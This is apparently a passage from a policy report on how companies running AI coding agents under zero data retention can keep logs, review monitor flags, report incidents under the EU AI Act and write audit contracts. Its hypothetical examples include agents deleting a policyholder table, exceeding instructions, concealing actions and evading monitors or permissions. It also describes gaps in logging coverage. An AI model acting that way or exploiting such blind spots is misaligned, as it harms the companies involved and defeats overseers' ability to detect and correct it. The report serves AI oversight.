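| 100% | 10 | 9 days | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 18 days | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 months | 30 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 15 months | 150 |

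Good auditing at a few companies cannot make up for a lack of reports from the rest. Even if the insurer investigated its own loss perfectly, it would contribute only one report.

### Reasons to stay silent

A company whose agent has gone wrong may want the provider's help but fear a lawsuit. A written account of the incident could also reach its clients or its regulator. If an employee misused the agent, an honest report might lead the provider to cut off the company's access to the model.

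Reporting a false alarm carries none of these risks, so the verdicts that reach a provider may overstate how often its monitor is wrong. If engineers responded by raising the score needed for a flag, the monitor would miss more real cases.

Pressure can also come from inside the company, because a reviewer may answer to the manager who introduced the agent and who would prefer not to hear that it is dangerous. For formal assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a checklist from an industry association, recommends oversight by a board committee or similar body, so that the people who manage AI systems cannot influence the result.

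### How many companies review their agents' work?

No research institute appears to have published a survey of how many companies log what their AI agents do, or how many have someone read the logs. The published guidance on what companies should do is weak evidence of what they actually do.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance checklist, an auditor examines how a company checks its employees' use of AI tools through usage logs and session monitoring. The auditor also confirms that the company monitors its agents for policy violations and unexpected behaviour. A company could pass by showing that it has a monitoring system, even if nobody has read a flagged transcript for months.

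*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives a less encouraging picture of smaller companies. It describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof that people oversee their AI systems. It argues that better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a practitioner's impression without figures, but a provider could use the same list to check whether a customer is ready to review flags.

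### Tools for auditing agents

Anthropic's main tool for this purpose is an interface that lets customers retrieve records of their own use. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes an Activity Feed of events such as logins and new chats. Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, so if a break-in were discovered after seven months, an investigator could still read the transcript.

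ZDR removes this source. The interface returns copies stored on Anthropic's servers, and according to Anthropic, it does not capture local sessions under ZDR. The companies that most need their own records, because they chose ZDR, therefore lose the most convenient way to get them.

Even without ZDR, the interface has gaps:

- Customers who connect their software to Claude with an API key can retrieve administrative events but no prompts or responses, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a page of frequently asked questions.
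- The Activity Feed starts when a customer first turns on the interface. If the insurer turned it on after losing its table, it would find no earlier events.
- When Anthropic added Claude Code transcripts in August 2026, it left out sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains.

A ZDR customer can instead use OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. Claude Code can send a record of each event to a collector the customer runs, and these records can include prompts and responses. The insurer would have to set this up before an incident, choose to include the prompts and responses, and put the collector where its agents cannot change the records.

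| Source | What it contains | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Feed | Logins, file uploads and administrative changes | Available, but without prompts, outputs or commands |
| Session transcripts from Anthropic | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Not captured for local sessions |
| OpenTelemetry records | Events, with prompts and responses if the customer chooses | Available, in the customer's own collector |
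| Transcripts on programmers' disks | Whole sessions | Available, for 30 days by default |

Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which send each prompt to the customer's own security server, where it can be rejected before the model processes it. This helps less with agents than with people, because an agent's command is in the model's answer. The customer's software would run the deletion before the security server received the command as part of the next prompt, so the hook could stop the agent's next step but not the deletion.

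Most large security teams gather alerts and logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which searches them together. The insurer could feed its agent records, EFS alerts and database logs into a SIEM and create a rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent deletes a table without an approved ticket. The reviewers need oversight too, since they can read their colleagues' work. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, each use of the Compliance API creates its own event, so a company can check who has looked at its records.

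Customers can check on the provider in a similar way. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that records when an Anthropic employee opens a customer's content. The log omits automated scans, but it shows when an automated system preserves content encrypted under the customer's key. A customer who sees such an entry could ask why the provider kept the session and start its own review.

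### Log and incident duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some customers to keep logs and report serious incidents. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and the company that supplies the system a provider. The provider may not be the company that developed the underlying model.

The Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control.

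The Act therefore does not prohibit ZDR. A company that stores nothing has no logs under its control, so the customer has to keep its own. The 30 days that Claude Code and EFS normally provide would be too short. But the Act requires records of events, not necessarily whole transcripts. A list of commands and times might comply, but it would not help an investigator learn why the model acted.

The rules would also not cover many agents. An AI system that set the insurer's health insurance prices would probably be high-risk, but the coding agent that deleted the insurer's table of policyholders' accounts probably would not be, because fixing billing software is not among the listed uses.

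#### Reporting serious incidents

If the deployer of a high-risk system identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must also stop using the system. Article 26 further requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

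These duties resemble what customers would need to do for AI control, but the report may not reach the company that can retrain the model. If the insurer built its own pricing system on Claude, it would generally count as the system's provider, so a report to the provider would go to the insurer itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but they can report only the incidents they know about.

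The Act already requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the developer of a model inside it. Under the amended wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The developer must therefore help the insurer, but the insurer does not have to send its transcripts to the developer. The two companies could add that duty to the agreement.

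The Act also lets banks and insurers meet its monitoring duty by following existing governance rules for financial companies, which lawmakers did not write with misaligned agents in mind.

#### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the rules for listed uses such as hiring and insurance pricing now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

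Before then, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plans that providers will need for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a deadline of 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The template could cover how deployers will report what their reviewers find. National authorities will supervise most deployers, according to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, so enforcement may vary by country.

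Companies that use any AI system, including coding agents, have a broader duty to support their employees' "AI literacy", but the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A short introductory course might satisfy this duty without teaching anyone to read an agent's transcript.

### Outside auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and advises companies not to rely only on their provider's audits. An annual assessment can show whether the insurer keeps logs and follows its own procedures, but it comes too late for judging individual flags, which someone has to read within hours or days.

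A company could hire a specialist firm to review its flags under a confidentiality agreement. If one firm served all 100 companies in the earlier example, it would see a true flag almost daily and might notice the same fault at several clients. The clients would have to let the firm warn the provider, with their names and confidential details removed.

An outside auditing firm would be another company with access to confidential text, which many customers wanted to avoid. It could reduce the risk by working on the customer's own systems and keeping no copies, but some material would probably remain off limits. It would also depend on its customers for income, so the contract should protect its right to report a serious finding.

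#### METR's access

METR's work shows how much an outside auditor can learn with good access. It read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February risk report, and its investigators read about 1,300 full transcripts at OpenAI. These materials concerned the companies' own models, tests and staff, so the companies could choose to share them. But a company cannot share a customer's transcripts if it never stored them or cannot read them.

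Anthropic has let outside researchers study how people use Claude without showing them any conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Claude read about 250,000 conversations for each team and answered questions the researchers had written, such as what task the user was working on. The system clustered similar answers and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or users. The researchers received descriptions and counts of the remaining clusters.

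All the conversations came from individuals' accounts. Anthropic excluded its business plans and API customers, so even these limited results don't cover any enterprise deployments. METR's sample came from Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic could remove results to protect privacy or confidential information, or to avoid helping people misuse Claude, but it had no say over the researchers' conclusions. It redacted or removed groups that accounted for about 3% of METR's conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

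A similar system could probably run on records that business customers hold, and it would be useful for finding common problems. A provider might learn, for example, that agents exceeded their instructions in 2% of sessions that involved databases. But the system protects privacy by dropping groups with too few cases, which also hides rare events. If a fault appeared once in 100,000 sessions, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three cases on average, and the system would probably drop them. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would protect users better but hide more of these events.

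Anthropic also warned its partners that the descriptions can mislead. If asked to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. An auditor using the system should word questions so that Claude can answer that nothing was wrong, and have an authorised person check any worrying result against the original sessions.

### What a workable contract would specify

A ZDR contract could make customer auditing much more reliable by specifying which records the customer keeps, how quickly it reviews flags, what it reports, and who may investigate a serious incident. The terms below are suggestions, and the times in them are illustrative.

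#### Records

The customer should keep the whole transcript of each agent session, including tool results and whatever reasoning the provider makes available, and store copies where the agent cannot alter them. The customer's reviewers also need a way to read these copies, because EFS seals the records it stores.

Six months would be a sensible minimum for agents that can change important systems. It would match the AI Act's rule for logs and cover many incidents that people discover late. The insurer's agents in the earlier example produce 100 million tokens of new text a day, or about 72 gigabytes over six months at four bytes per token. Even if every stored request repeated the earlier conversation and made the total 100 times larger, storage would cost only about $144 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Confidentiality is a stronger objection than cost, because a thief or a court could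 obtain six months of confidential work instead of one month's. Companies with especially sensitive material might keep ordinary sessions for 30 days and flagged ones for longer.

#### Review times

The seven days that EFS allows in some cases is too long for an agent that may still be causing damage. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for AI developers, includes deadlines for reporting serious incidents that depend on their severity. A contract could treat flags the same way:

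| Type of flag | Agent | First reading by a person | Report to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to another organisation, or signs of concealment | Paused immediately | Within 4 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Possible irreversible damage inside the company | Paused immediately | Within one working day | Within three working days |
| Any other flag | Keeps running | Within seven days | With the verdict |

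Pausing the agent whenever the monitor flags something is practical if flags are rare. The insurer received only one a day, and most would not be severe. The software should also preserve the session automatically as soon as a flag arrives, so the evidence survives even if the reviewer is away.

#### Duty to report

For every flag, the customer should report whether it was correct and briefly explain what the user asked for and what the agent did. The customer should also report any serious harm that the monitor missed. It can remove names and other confidential details from these reports.

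Customers are more likely to report honestly if the contract protects them. The provider could promise not to penalise a company for reporting a misaligned action, and to remove its name before warning others. It could not make the same promise about deliberate misuse, or stop a court from ordering either company to disclose a report. The provider could also use staged transcripts to check that reviewers were reading their flags, without seeing any confidential text.

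#### Access after a serious incident

The contract should specify which incidents give investigators access, because a company may refuse it once its lawyers are worried about a claim. Good candidates are harm to another organisation, deliberate evasion of a permission or a monitor, and similar flags at several customers.

The investigators could come from the provider or from an outside firm that both sides approved beforehand. They would read and replay the relevant sessions on the customer's premises and take away their conclusions but not the text. As METR did at OpenAI, they should keep the right to say whether redactions affected those conclusions.

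A small company may not have the staff to meet these terms. It could pay an outside firm to review its flags, or accept ordinary retention for its most powerful agents and keep ZDR for the rest. Providers already approve ZDR customer by customer, so they could make these duties a condition of approval, at least for agents that can do serious damage.
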